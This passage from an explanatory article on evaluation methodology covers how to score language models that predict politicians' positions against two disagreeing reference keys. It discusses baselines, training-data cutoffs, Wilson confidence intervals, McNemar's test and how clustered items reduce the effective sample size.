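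The tester has to calculate the baseline separately for each key. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows why. Both an AI model and the study's participants scored higher against an independent radiologist's labels than against the original ones. But the corrected set had 21 images of one class and 6 of the other, so always giving the more common answer would have scored 77.8 per cent, exactly the same as the AI model.

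A separate score for items on which the references disagree matters even if the overall ranking of models is stable. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 image-recognition models. Removing wrongly labelled images left the overall ranking unchanged on one common measure, but the old and new labels ranked the models very differently on the images whose labels had been corrected.

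The results should also give the date of every stated position and vote, and the date the model's training data ended. If a model's data ended in July, between Vogt's answer in March and her vote in November, the model may match her answer only because its data didn't include the vote. A newer model might match the vote because its data includes it, without being any better at predicting politicians. If a chatbot can search the web, the tester also needs to record when it answered and whether it searched.

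### How many discordant items are enough

The estimate of *q* depends on the number of discordant items, however large the whole test is. A suitable 95 per cent confidence interval is the Wilson interval. If the model sides with the stated position on a share *p* of *n* discordant items, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

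For a model that sides with the stated position 70 per cent of the time, this gives:

| Discordant items | Sides with the stated position | 95% interval for *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 48% to 85% |
| 100 | 70 | 60% to 78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65% to 74% |

With 20 items, the interval includes 50 per cent, so the tester can't tell which record the model tends to follow. About 100 independent items give a usable estimate, to within roughly 10 points. Finding that many would take about 730 matched items for Swiss MPs, 370 for US environmental votes and just over 200 for Dutch governing parties.

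The simpler interval that many evaluations use, which is based on the normal distribution, is unreliable for samples this small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that, with 100 items, these 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. If a model's answers match the stated position on all 20 items, the simpler interval includes only 100 per cent, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 per cent.

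A tester can check whether a model's two scores differ by more than chance with McNemar's test, which uses only the discordant items. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies it to pairs of models, with an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs. For one model scored against two keys, the exact test gives a probability of about 12 per cent for a split at least as uneven as 14–6 if the model has no tendency either way. To find out whether a change of key affects two models differently, the tester should compare their values of *q* directly. Kulshreshtha and colleagues likewise recommend testing the change in the gap, because two leads may not differ significantly even when only one of them is statistically significant.

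No single Swiss MP could supply enough items. The 254 MPs in the data of Fivaz and colleagues had an average of 18.9 matched votes each, and so fewer than three discordant ones. Pooling them all gives about 658 discordant items, but these come from only 34 questions. A model that misunderstands one bill may get it wrong for every MP, so the items aren't independent. With *n* items in groups of average size *m*, and a correlation *ρ* between the model's results within a group, the effective number is roughly

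*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If *ρ* were 0.2, the 658 items would provide only about as much information as 140 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides standard errors that account for such groups, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these too can give inaccurate intervals in small tests, and they recommend Bayesian methods instead. Adding more bills would help more than adding more MPs who voted on the same 34 questions. Asking the model the same question again would help even less, because when Kreutner and colleagues repeated their questions, the models predicted the same vote every time in 87.1 per cent of cases.
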